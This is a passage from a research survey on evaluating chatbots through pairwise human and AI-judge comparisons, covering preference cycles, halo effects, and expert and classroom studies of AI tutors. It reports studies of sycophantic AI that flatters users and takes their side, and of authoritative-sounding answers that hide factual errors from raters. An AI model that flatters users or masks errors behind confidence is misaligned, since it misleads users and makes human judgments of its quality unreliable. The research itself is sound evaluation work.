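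The Bradley–Terry model can fit poorly even when preferences contain no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into an ordered part and a circular part. Suppose α measures the ordered part and β the circular part, and that, in Bradley–Terry units, A leads B by α + β, B leads C by α + β, and A leads C by 2α − β. If β is zero, the gaps add up as the model requires. As β grows, A's lead over C shrinks, but C overtakes A only when β is more than twice α. In the earlier example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 72%, α is about 0.60 and β about 0.25, which is enough to spoil the fit but far below the 1.2 needed to create a cycle.

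Two other analyses used early votes from Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the votes violated stronger forms of transitivity, but GPT-4 beat each of the other systems in the paper's selection more than half the time, so there was no cycle at the top. Khalaf and colleagues also found no cycle at the top in later votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied a method based on maximal lotteries to 33,000 conversations with 20 systems and found a cycle of three. There were about 170 conversations per pair on average, some of them ties, so a cycle among systems of similar quality could easily be due to chance.

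All of these analyses pool votes from many people, so they can't show whether any one person chose in a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

### AI judges and their cycles

AI judges can make thousands of comparisons, which would be impractical for a person. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that sets of three AI systems gave to the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three systems were about equally good. A judge with a consistent order would produce cycles at the same rates if 4% to 9% of its choices were wrong at random. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles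 on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. Xu and colleagues think it could not tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all instructions to get overall win rates for 20 systems. A few appeared when the researchers used a single random order for each pair of answers instead of both orders. An overall ranking can therefore be free of cycles even when many of the choices behind it are inconsistent. Pooling votes can also produce a cycle when each voter's choices are consistent.

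Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, came closer to the kind of test that people's choices need. They had seven AI systems choose repeatedly between all pairs of 50 items, using four wordings of the instructions and both orders of presentation. Depending on the task, the systems chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. The researchers then compared these choices with ones simulated from a single ranking with random noise. In nearly every case, the real choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the noise could explain, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same.

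Some of these violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each choice comes from one of several consistent orders, much as Regenwetter and colleagues had proposed for people. This model often predicted new choices better than a single order did. On some tasks the orders seemed to reflect different values, but on others they reflected confusion about facts. One system ranked Denver 41st by population among 50 US cities in its main order, but third in two others.

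These results are not evidence about people, because an AI system's inconsistencies may come from its training or from sensitivity to the position of an answer, which people may not share. Chawla and colleagues analysed human votes on the runaway-car dilemmas and found three orders of preference, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first mostly spared children and pregnant women, while the second favoured doctors and executives. But they pooled many people's votes, so the three orders may belong to different groups, each with consistent preferences.

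## Experiments on whether attributes can be judged separately

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when army officers rated their subordinates, their ratings of separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. He concluded that officers formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and they also use the term when one striking quality, such as good looks, influences judgments of the others.

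Judges of AI systems could do the same. Suppose Heron and Lark are equally accurate, but people like Heron more, by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If half of that gap carries over into judgments of accuracy, Heron will win 62% of the comparisons on accuracy. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not move it towards the correct figure of 50%.

### Why two questions can give the same ranking

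Similar answers to two questions do not prove that there is a halo effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between people's and AI judges' assessments of chatbots, with no clear difference between the categories they assessed. The researchers took this as a sign that people's judgments are stable. But there are at least three reasons why different questions might give much the same result:

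- The systems really do differ in the same way on both attributes. A system that understands questions better may give answers that are both clearer and more accurate.
- Judges read the questions as the same. Someone who has to say which system was more helpful and which did the task better may see one question in two wordings.
- One impression drives both answers, which is the halo effect.

Differences between judges can also make answers correlate, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect*. Suppose some judges like chatty systems and find chatty explanations clearer, while others like brief systems and find brief explanations clearer. Liking and clarity will then correlate even if neither judgment influences the other.

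Researchers need other designs to tell these explanations apart, such as changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed. If judges rate the same facts as more accurate when the tone is friendlier, a real difference in accuracy can't be the reason. Judges may still have misunderstood the question, so the instructions must define "accurate".

Researchers can also give each question to separate judges, so that nobody's answer to one question influences their answer to the other. If the two groups rank the systems differently, they can't have been treating the questions as the same or answering both from one general impression. Matching rankings are ambiguous, because both groups may have formed the same general impression. In Smith and colleagues' turn-by-turn method, for instance, each conversation used only one question, and the results were similar across questions.

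Researchers can also check judges' opinions on some attributes, such as factual accuracy, against outside sources. No such check exists for how pleasant a system is to talk to.

### One instructor, two manners

To vary only a teacher's warmth, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. In one he was warm and respected his students, and in the other he was cold and distrusted them. Each of 118 students watched one interview and rated how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

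The students who saw the warm version liked him more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half who saw the warm version found his accent appealing, but the great majority who saw the cold version found it irritating. He might have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Silent films could not show whether his accent had changed.

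The students did not notice the effect. Most of those asked said that their liking for him had not influenced their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Judges' explanations of their own choices, such as the written reasons in ACUTE-Eval, are therefore a poor way to detect a halo effect.

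### Voices in customer-service calls

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) used separate judges in a study of synthetic speech, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They started with 120 short replies that actors had improvised while playing customer-service representatives. Text-to-speech systems from six companies then spoke the same words, using eight voices per system. Listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then two versions of the reply, all filtered to sound like a telephone call.

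The researchers randomly assigned each listener one of two questions. Half answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and half answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Both groups heard the same pairs, in both orders.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Two different systems | One system and the actor's recording |
| Pairs of recordings | 720 | 708 |
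| Listeners asked about human-likeness | 229 | 99 |
| Listeners asked about preference | 226 | 100 |
| Total judgments | 13,649 | 5,868 |

In Study 1, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each question, with extra terms for differences between listeners, voices and individual recordings. The table shows how often listeners would choose each of four systems over an average one.

| System | More like a real person | Preferred to talk to | Is the change significant? |
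|---|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% | Yes |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% | No |
| Google | 33% | 49% | Yes |

The other two systems' rankings hardly changed. Cartesia came first on preference and nearly tied with Rime for first on human-likeness, and OpenAI came last on both.

If listeners had answered both questions from a single impression, every system's score on one question would be the same multiple of its score on the other. The multiple need not be 1, because listeners might answer one question more consistently. Girard and colleagues tested for this pattern and rejected it (χ² = 25.6 with 4 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). For example, according to the model, listeners would choose Rime over Google about 81% of the time as the more human voice but only about half the time as the one to talk to, which a single impression could not produce.

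In Study 2, listeners chose the systems over the human actors 19% of the time on human-likeness and 36% of the time on preference. Cartesia reached 49% on preference, level with the actors. Part of the increase from 19% to 36% may arise only because people agree less about whom they would like to talk to than about who seems human, since disagreement pulls every figure towards 50%.

The two judgments were still related. On both questions, listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. Of the seven features of delivery the researchers measured, only variation in pitch had a clearly different effect on the two judgments, mattering more for preference. This may be because someone who sounds bored can still sound human but is less pleasant to talk to.

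The study shows that people as a group can distinguish these two attributes when each person answers only one question. It does not show whether one person answering both questions would judge them separately. Listeners also didn't have to judge content, because both versions used the same words. Accuracy is harder to judge than a voice because listeners can't tell whether a statement is true just by hearing it.

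### Confident answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone changes how many factual errors people find. They had five AI systems summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, producing 1,500 answers in total. For some answers, they gave the systems hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. For the rest, they asked for simple or complex language, or gave no special instruction.

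Online workers saw two answers at a time but did not choose between them. One group marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, another rated its overall quality from one to five, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found factual errors.

| Instruction to the system | Online workers | Researchers |
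|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors in those answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in the cautious answers. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). On its own, this correlation could mean that confidence made answers seem better or that good answers seemed more confident.

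The hidden instructions changed more than tone. Cautious systems refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% with no instruction, and their answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers' figures alone could therefore reflect real differences in accuracy, which makes the researchers' own check essential. But the researchers knew what effect they were looking for, and they checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between their own figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between their figure and the workers' figure for the authoritative answers is too large to be due to chance.

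An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to a pure test of the halo effect. Among 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues included some that responded to a different request from the one on the screen. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely than the others to contain false statements or contradict itself. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more contradictory. The instructions had explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality and contradiction, so the workers were more likely swayed by a bad general impression than confused about the question.

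Judges did not mark the same answers more often for repetition, refusal or poor formatting, which are easy to see. People may rely on a general impression mainly when an attribute takes effort to check.

The AI systems in these experiments are long out of date. More recent evidence on confidence, such as *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, comes mostly from AI judges, but experiments on flattery have used newer systems and human participants.

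### Advice that takes the user's side

A judge who is told they were right in a quarrel may rate the adviser higher in every respect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such advice on 1,604 people. A sycophantic AI excessively agrees with or flatters the user. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

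In the two experiments with imagined dilemmas, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the community. In the live experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

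Each person saw and rated only one kind of advice, so these were not comparisons. The table shows the estimated effect of supportive advice, in points on scales from one to seven.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
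| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In the live chat, supporting the user also raised trust in the system. Participants rated the supportive system 8% higher for ability and 9% higher for moral character, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

This need not be a halo effect, because people who believe they were right will reasonably think that an adviser who agrees with them is more capable than one who does not. The experiments also cannot show how much flattery raised the ratings and how much criticism lowered them, because the comparison group was told they were wrong. There was no neutral group, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support.

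The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined dilemmas than for the live chat. In the dilemmas, other people had independently judged that the person was at fault. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, and someone who has done nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. All three experiments measured intentions, so it is unknown what people did about their conflicts afterwards. In letters to the other person, though, 50% of those who had received supportive advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

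The two experiments with imagined dilemmas offer cleaner evidence on the halo effect. One varied the stated source of identical replies. Participants who believed a person wrote the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's moral character 1.09 points more than those who believed an AI wrote it. This is a good reason to hide the names of systems in comparisons. In the other experiment, Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant overall effect on ratings of quality or trust, so a friendly manner does not always improve other ratings, at least in a single written reply.

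### Separate scores and outside checks

The simplest remedy is to ask about each attribute separately. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this on answers with known faults. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Online workers compared every pair of answers to each question in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons, and experts compared a sample of 200.

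When asked one overall question, the workers' choices gave long answers with several major factual errors a score of 1,025 Elo points and short correct answers 970. This gap implies that they would choose the error-filled answer about 58% of the time. The errors were easy to notice; for example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The experts preferred the short correct answers, which scored 1,029 points with them, while the long ones scored 892.

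Wu and Aji then replaced the overall question with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This did not significantly improve the workers' judgments. For accuracy, the workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, practically a tie. A separate question about accuracy cannot help judges who do not check the facts. The same workers also answered all three questions about each pair, so the experiment does not show whether judgments would have been better if a different group had answered each question.

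The experts' scores for accuracy closely matched their scores on the overall question. Wu and Aji took this as evidence that experts put accuracy first. That is plausible, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and the experts did penalise them. Without known errors, a general impression that shaped both scores could explain the match equally well.

GPT-4 improved most as a judge, and it ranked answers by how serious their factual errors were. But even GPT-4 mixed the attributes. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge only language, it gave long correct answers 1,415 points and long answers with major factual errors 995, although neither kind contained deliberate language mistakes. Some of the gap may be justified, because their definition of language included coherence, and absurd advice may seem incoherent.

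Asking people about attributes can also change their overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from people who had first checked each answer for errors and from people who had not. The first group's ratings correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error. An evaluator who wants people's ordinary preference should therefore ask for it before the attribute questions, or ask different people about the attributes. An evaluator who wants a more careful judgment might ask about errors first.

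Developers can use separate questions in training data as well. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had people compare replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate statistical model on each set of answers. This avoids the accidental compromise that Siththaranjan and colleagues produced when they pooled the two kinds of judgment without labeling which was which. But if a judge dislikes a reply and marks it down on both questions, that dislike affects both sets of data, and labeling the answers by question doesn't remove it.

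Evaluators can assess accuracy by fact-checking instead of voting. Telling ordinary judges to check facts is not enough. Hosking and colleagues' workers were told to use Google or Wikipedia, but still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. Qualified people do better but cost more. Wu and Aji's experts, who also made mistakes, needed about two minutes per comparison, so judging all 5,280 pairs would have taken them about 176 hours. Long conversations would take longer. A practical compromise is to let many people vote on preference and have a few specialists check a random sample of conversations for errors.

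Automatic measures also need checking against listeners' judgments. Girard and colleagues tried three programs that predict how natural a voice will sound to listeners. All three scored the human actors below every synthetic system, although listeners thought the actors sounded the most human.

### Whether an overall preference needs separable parts

Someone who defends the overall question can accept most of this evidence. Diners can know which of two restaurants they prefer without knowing how much of the difference comes from the food and how much from the service. If a confident manner makes people enjoy a system more, the overall question correctly measures that enjoyment. The halo effect causes an error only when an evaluator treats the answers as separate facts about accuracy, clarity or trustworthiness.

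Murphy and colleagues reviewed studies of the halo effect in workplace ratings and concluded that researchers had not managed to separate real links between qualities from illusory ones, and that the harm done by halo errors was often unclear. They proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes. This gives some support to the view that correlated attribute scores are no reason to discard the overall preference judges gave alongside them.

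The defence works best when people are the authority on what is being measured, such as which voice they would rather talk to. It is weaker when a preference depends on a mistaken belief. A judge who prefers an authoritative-sounding answer because it seems correct might switch after learning that it is wrong. Evaluators could measure how often this happens by showing judges a fact-check and asking the overall question again.

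Flattery is a harder case because people may keep preferring a supportive adviser after learning how it affects them. Their preference would be sincere and well informed, but a company that wanted to help its users resolve conflicts would still have a reason to choose the less supportive system.

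## Expert panels on tutoring conversations, and a classroom trial

A student with homework due tomorrow may prefer a chatbot that gives the answer, while a teacher would usually prefer one that asks questions until the student works it out. Google has tested AI tutors from both points of view, although experienced tutors played the students in its studies.

Google's LearnLM is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in following instructions about how to teach. In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's LearnLM team compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro.

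### Scripted lessons with two tutors

The team first wrote 49 scenarios, drawing on suggestions from schools, education companies and Google's own product teams. Each scenario gives a subject, a learning goal, the student's personality, a plan for the conversation and the student's first message. It also includes instructions for the AI tutor, like those a school might write. In one scenario, a high-school student who found *Hamlet* dry has to discuss Yorick's skull in class the next day. The student wants a quick explanation, argues with the tutor and keeps changing the subject. The tutor's instructions are to make a plan, guide the student through it and stop once the student understands.

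The role-players had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. After training and a quiz, each picked a scenario and acted it out with LearnLM and with one competing system, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both systems received the same instructions and the same first message, but the conversations then developed separately. Each conversation had to last at least ten turns, five from each side. The role-player answered questions about each system and then compared the two.

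About three other experts with similar qualifications then read each pair of transcripts. After each transcript, they rated the tutor on 29 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly", using a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. After reading both, they answered five comparative questions: which tutor taught better, was more like a very good human tutor, followed its instructions better, adapted better to the student, and did more to help the student reach the learning goal. They answered these also on a seven-point scale, from "first tutor was much better" to "second tutor was much better".

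The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. It gives two different counts for each group of experts (186 and 168 role-players, 248 and 228 readers) and does not explain the discrepancy.

Every pair included LearnLM, so nobody compared Claude with GPT-4o, for example. The results can therefore show how LearnLM did against each rival, but not whether the experts' choices were transitive.

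### What "preference strength" means

The readers preferred LearnLM with an average "preference strength" of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are average answers on the seven-point scale, not win rates, and come from a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between scenarios.

The ends of the scale probably count as −100% and +100%, which would make "slightly better" worth 33%. On that scale, readers on average rated LearnLM almost "slightly better" than GPT-4o. Against the other two rivals, they placed it only about a third of the way from "about the same" to "slightly better".

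The same average can come from very different votes. The invented examples below all give a preference strength of 11%.

| Readers' answers | Readers who prefer LearnLM |
|---|---|
| Everyone finds one tutor "slightly better" | 67% |
| Everyone finds one tutor "much better" | 56% |
| LearnLM's supporters find it "much better", and the others find the rival "slightly better" | 33% |

In the last example, LearnLM loses two thirds of the comparisons but still has a positive score. Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Asking readers how much better one tutor is than the other gives evaluators information that a simple vote leaves out, but it brings back a problem of rating scales, because one reader's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

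### Why role-players and readers may disagree

The headline figures come only from the readers. According to an appendix, the role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Since both groups were experienced tutors, a difference in expertise is unlikely to be the reason. Role-players had to keep up their part, which left them less attention for judging the teaching. Readers may have noticed things that the role-players missed, unlike in Svikhnushina and Pu's study of emotional conversations, where the readers seemed to be the ones who missed things.

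The readers had also rated each tutor on 29 statements about teaching before they compared the two. This may have changed what they looked for, just as checking answers for errors changed people's overall ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The questions differed too. Role-players said which tutor they preferred and which conversation was the better experience, while readers said which tutor taught better. (The team's description of the role-players' results also mentions questions that are missing from its list of what they answered.)

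Part of the gap may be statistical, because each pair had about three readers but only one role-player. In a smaller study in the same report, 18 medical students acted out scenarios with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach medicine read the transcripts. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM, while the students had no decisive preference. But the students' average preference for LearnLM as the more enjoyable tutor was 9.9%, higher than the physicians' 6.1% for better teaching. The students' average was less certain because there were only 290 conversations, or 145 pairs, so the study is poor evidence that students and teachers want different things.

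### The reasons role-players gave

The role-players wrote 1,024 explanations of their preferences. The team recorded the themes in each of 203 randomly chosen explanations, without knowing which systems they were about. The table shows six themes, chosen because people who preferred LearnLM and people who preferred a rival mentioned them at different rates.

| Theme | Preferred LearnLM (94 people's explanations) | Preferred the rival (80) |
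|---|---|---|
| Giving away answers | 34% | 19% |
| Challenging the learner | 33% | 16% |
| Keeping to the topic | 21% | 10% |
| Conversational style, including warmth | 32% | 36% |
| Amount of information | 20% | 25% |
| Clarity | 16% | 20% |

The first three differences suggest that LearnLM's supporters liked it for making them work. The last three are small enough to be due to chance, so there is little evidence that people who chose a rival cared more about warmth or clarity. The percentages also count unfavourable mentions. One role-player complained that LearnLM was reluctant to give answers even when the student clearly needed them.

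People may also be wrong about their own reasons, like the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. The role-players' separate ratings of each tutor suggest that warmth mattered more than the table implies. Role-players who rated a tutor as warmer were more willing to use it again, even after the team controlled for their ratings of its competence. A halo effect could explain some of this link, because the same person gave all three ratings.

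The readers rated LearnLM highest on average in every category of their questionnaire and on almost all 29 statements. A good general impression of LearnLM could have raised all its ratings. But its lead was largest on encouraging active learning, stimulating curiosity and helping students reflect on their own thinking, so the readers probably distinguished between qualities to some extent.

### Scripted scenarios or free topics

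The team used scripts because unscripted conversations with AI systems often wander, which makes them hard to compare. With a script, several people can have much the same conversation with different systems. Scripts also let evaluators test every system with a difficult student. The readers judged that the role-players had followed their scripts in 93% of the conversations.

The drawback is narrower coverage, since the 49 scenarios cover core academic subjects and the kinds of student that their writers thought of. The role-players were also pretending to learn, so an expert playing a student who doesn't understand algebra had to guess whether an answer would clear up the student's confusion. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own training for a half-marathon can tell whether the answer cleared up their confusion.

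Google also wrote the scenarios, instructions and questionnaire that the experts used to judge its own system. It had trained LearnLM partly on people's judgments of how well replies followed instructions about teaching, and one of the five comparative questions was about the same skill. Hiding the systems' names prevents experts from favouring Google by name, but it does not make the criteria neutral. A tutor that insists on returning to the topic has an advantage in a scenario with an easily distracted student. Another developer might have written more scenarios about adults who only want a clear explanation.

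The questionnaire draws on widely accepted principles from research on learning. The team acknowledges that it still needs to work with more people in education to make sure the questionnaire suits all learners.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in an "arena for learning"

Google repeated the exercise with newer systems in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In May 2025, 189 educators acted out 49 scenarios in 1,333 pairs of conversations. Another 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of these pairs, about 3.2 per pair, and this time rated each tutor on 25 statements before comparing the two. As in 2024, the two conversations in a pair were separate. The team argues that sending both systems the same messages, as Chatbot Arena does, would not show how each tutor guides a student through a whole lesson.

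The systems were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o, including the one then used in the ChatGPT app (ChatGPT-4o). Readers preferred Gemini in 73.2% of its comparisons, excluding ties. The table shows how often they thought Gemini taught better than each rival. The last column gives each rival's accuracy on a separate test of finding students' mistakes in mathematics, on which Gemini scored 87.4%.

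| Rival | Gemini's win rate | Rival's accuracy on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 85.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 78.4% |

Of the four rivals, ChatGPT-4o did best with the expert readers but was only third at spotting mistakes, so the experts evidently cared about more than accuracy. The accuracy test was not fully independent, because the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark it.

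The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model and published a ranking of all five systems, with Gemini first and ChatGPT-4o second. However, Gemini seems to have taken part in every comparison. The 1,333 pairs average about 27 per scenario, and an average of 6.8 role-players acted out each scenario for each match-up of two systems. This implies about four match-ups per scenario, rather than the ten possible with five systems.

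If so, the order of the other four depends entirely on how badly each lost to Gemini. The Bradley–Terry model would predict that Claude beats GPT-4o 64% of the time, but no expert compared the two. The model would also fit any results perfectly, since it has four gaps between scores to match four win rates, so a good fit would not be evidence of transitivity.

The role-players and readers disagreed again, on nearly the same question. The role-players ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. The readers ranked Gemini clearly first when asked which tutor had better helped the student reach that goal. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." The team thinks the two groups disagreed because students like immediate help even when it is poor teaching.

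Response time is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Many role-players complained that Gemini was slow, and some described waits of several minutes. At least one preferred ChatGPT-4o because of the delay. The readers saw only finished transcripts, so they had no reason to mark Gemini down for the delays. Google was running Gemini on experimental equipment, and ordinary users may not have had the same delays. But response time affects anyone who uses a tutor, and readers can't judge it from a transcript.

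### A trial in UK classrooms

Neither panel measured learning. The LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi did so in a randomised trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). For seven weeks in May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools answered short sets of multiple-choice questions on the platform.

When a student got the first question in a set wrong, the platform provided help and then showed the question again. It had randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints about their mistakes and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, it chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human supervisor. The supervisor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it. The table shows how often students succeeded afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance.

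| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the set correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chatting with either kind of tutor helped students correct the original mistake much more than a hint did. The last row is a better test of learning, because students had to answer a new question without help. They did 5.5 percentage points better after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison covers 328 chats with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors. It includes only students who went on to the next topic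 the same day, so it does not show what they remembered later.

The result also reflects the combined work of LearnLM and its supervisors. The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. The most common reason for changing a draft (44% of changes) was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM's drafts often included further questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to leave. Expert readers had praised the 2024 version for making students think, but tutors working with real students often had to cut back its questioning.

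Supervision may have affected the comparison in other ways. In a simulation after the trial, supervised chats lasted 5.1 minutes on average and unsupervised human chats lasted 3.9 minutes, so the extra time could account for some of LearnLM's advantage. But some tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, and if they used these when working alone, the trial would understate the difference.

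The trial can't show whether the tutors that experts prefer also teach better. It compared LearnLM to hints and to human tutors, not to Claude, GPT-4o or the ordinary Gemini. Students might have learned as much from one of those systems under the same supervision. The trial also used a newer LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, not the version experts compared with other systems in 2024.

### Whether preferred tutors teach better

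A direct test would randomly assign students to AI systems that experts had already ranked, then test the students without help. Most trials don't do this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes one that compared lessons using a Gemini learning feature with ordinary lessons in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. In another, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto with or without ChatGPT, and those who had it did no better on an unassisted exam. Trials like these test whether AI helps, but they can't show which AI system helps most because each includes only one.

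*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, 2,383 students took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Scores rose by about six percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos, and human tutoring had a similar effect.

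In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise reviews of lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI tutors. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these reviews clearly separated most of the systems. But the students' gains did not differ detectably among the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections of the exam (p = 0.755), and students of some low-ranked systems learned about as much as those with human tutors.

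This result is a reason not to assume that experts' favourites teach best, but it does not show that all 12 taught equally well. Each AI tutor had roughly 165 sessions, and the standard deviation of students' gains was about 16 points, so a difference between two tutors would have to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. That is more than half the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos. In addition, the experts judged written materials rather than conversations.

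The experts' choices did reflect something students noticed. In the mathematics section, students tended to dispute fewer answers from the systems whose practice problems the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.71).

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps explain why some low-ranked systems taught well. In mathematics sessions, faster replies correlated with more messages from students, more messages correlated with more correct practice, and more correct practice correlated with larger gains. These correlations don't show that speed caused the gains, and they were not significant in the verbal section. But if speed helps students learn, experts who read lesson plans or transcripts will miss it, as the readers in Google's second panel missed Gemini's delays.

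Asking students instead of experts may not solve the problem. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that most measures of teaching quality were weakly or inconsistently linked to whether students rated an AI tutor's feedback as very helpful. Measures of how students engaged with the feedback predicted their ratings better. Northcutt and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI help without safeguards improved high-school students' results during mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they then worked alone. Students comparing tutors right after practice would not yet have known about that loss.

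## Surveys with stratified samples and several questions per pair

Tutors and physicians are a small part of the public that uses chatbots. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited people from the general public in similar numbers from 22 groups, or strata, so that no single group would dominate the ranking. The United States and the United Kingdom each had three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups, plus three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. One person could belong to several strata, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times.

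The survey covered 28 systems, and judges answered five questions about each pair: one about the overall winner and four about attributes. The median conversation had six turns, twice the required minimum. The task typically took 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour, so participants' pay for the roughly 24,000 comparisons came to about £54,000. An AI system checked for one-word or copied messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

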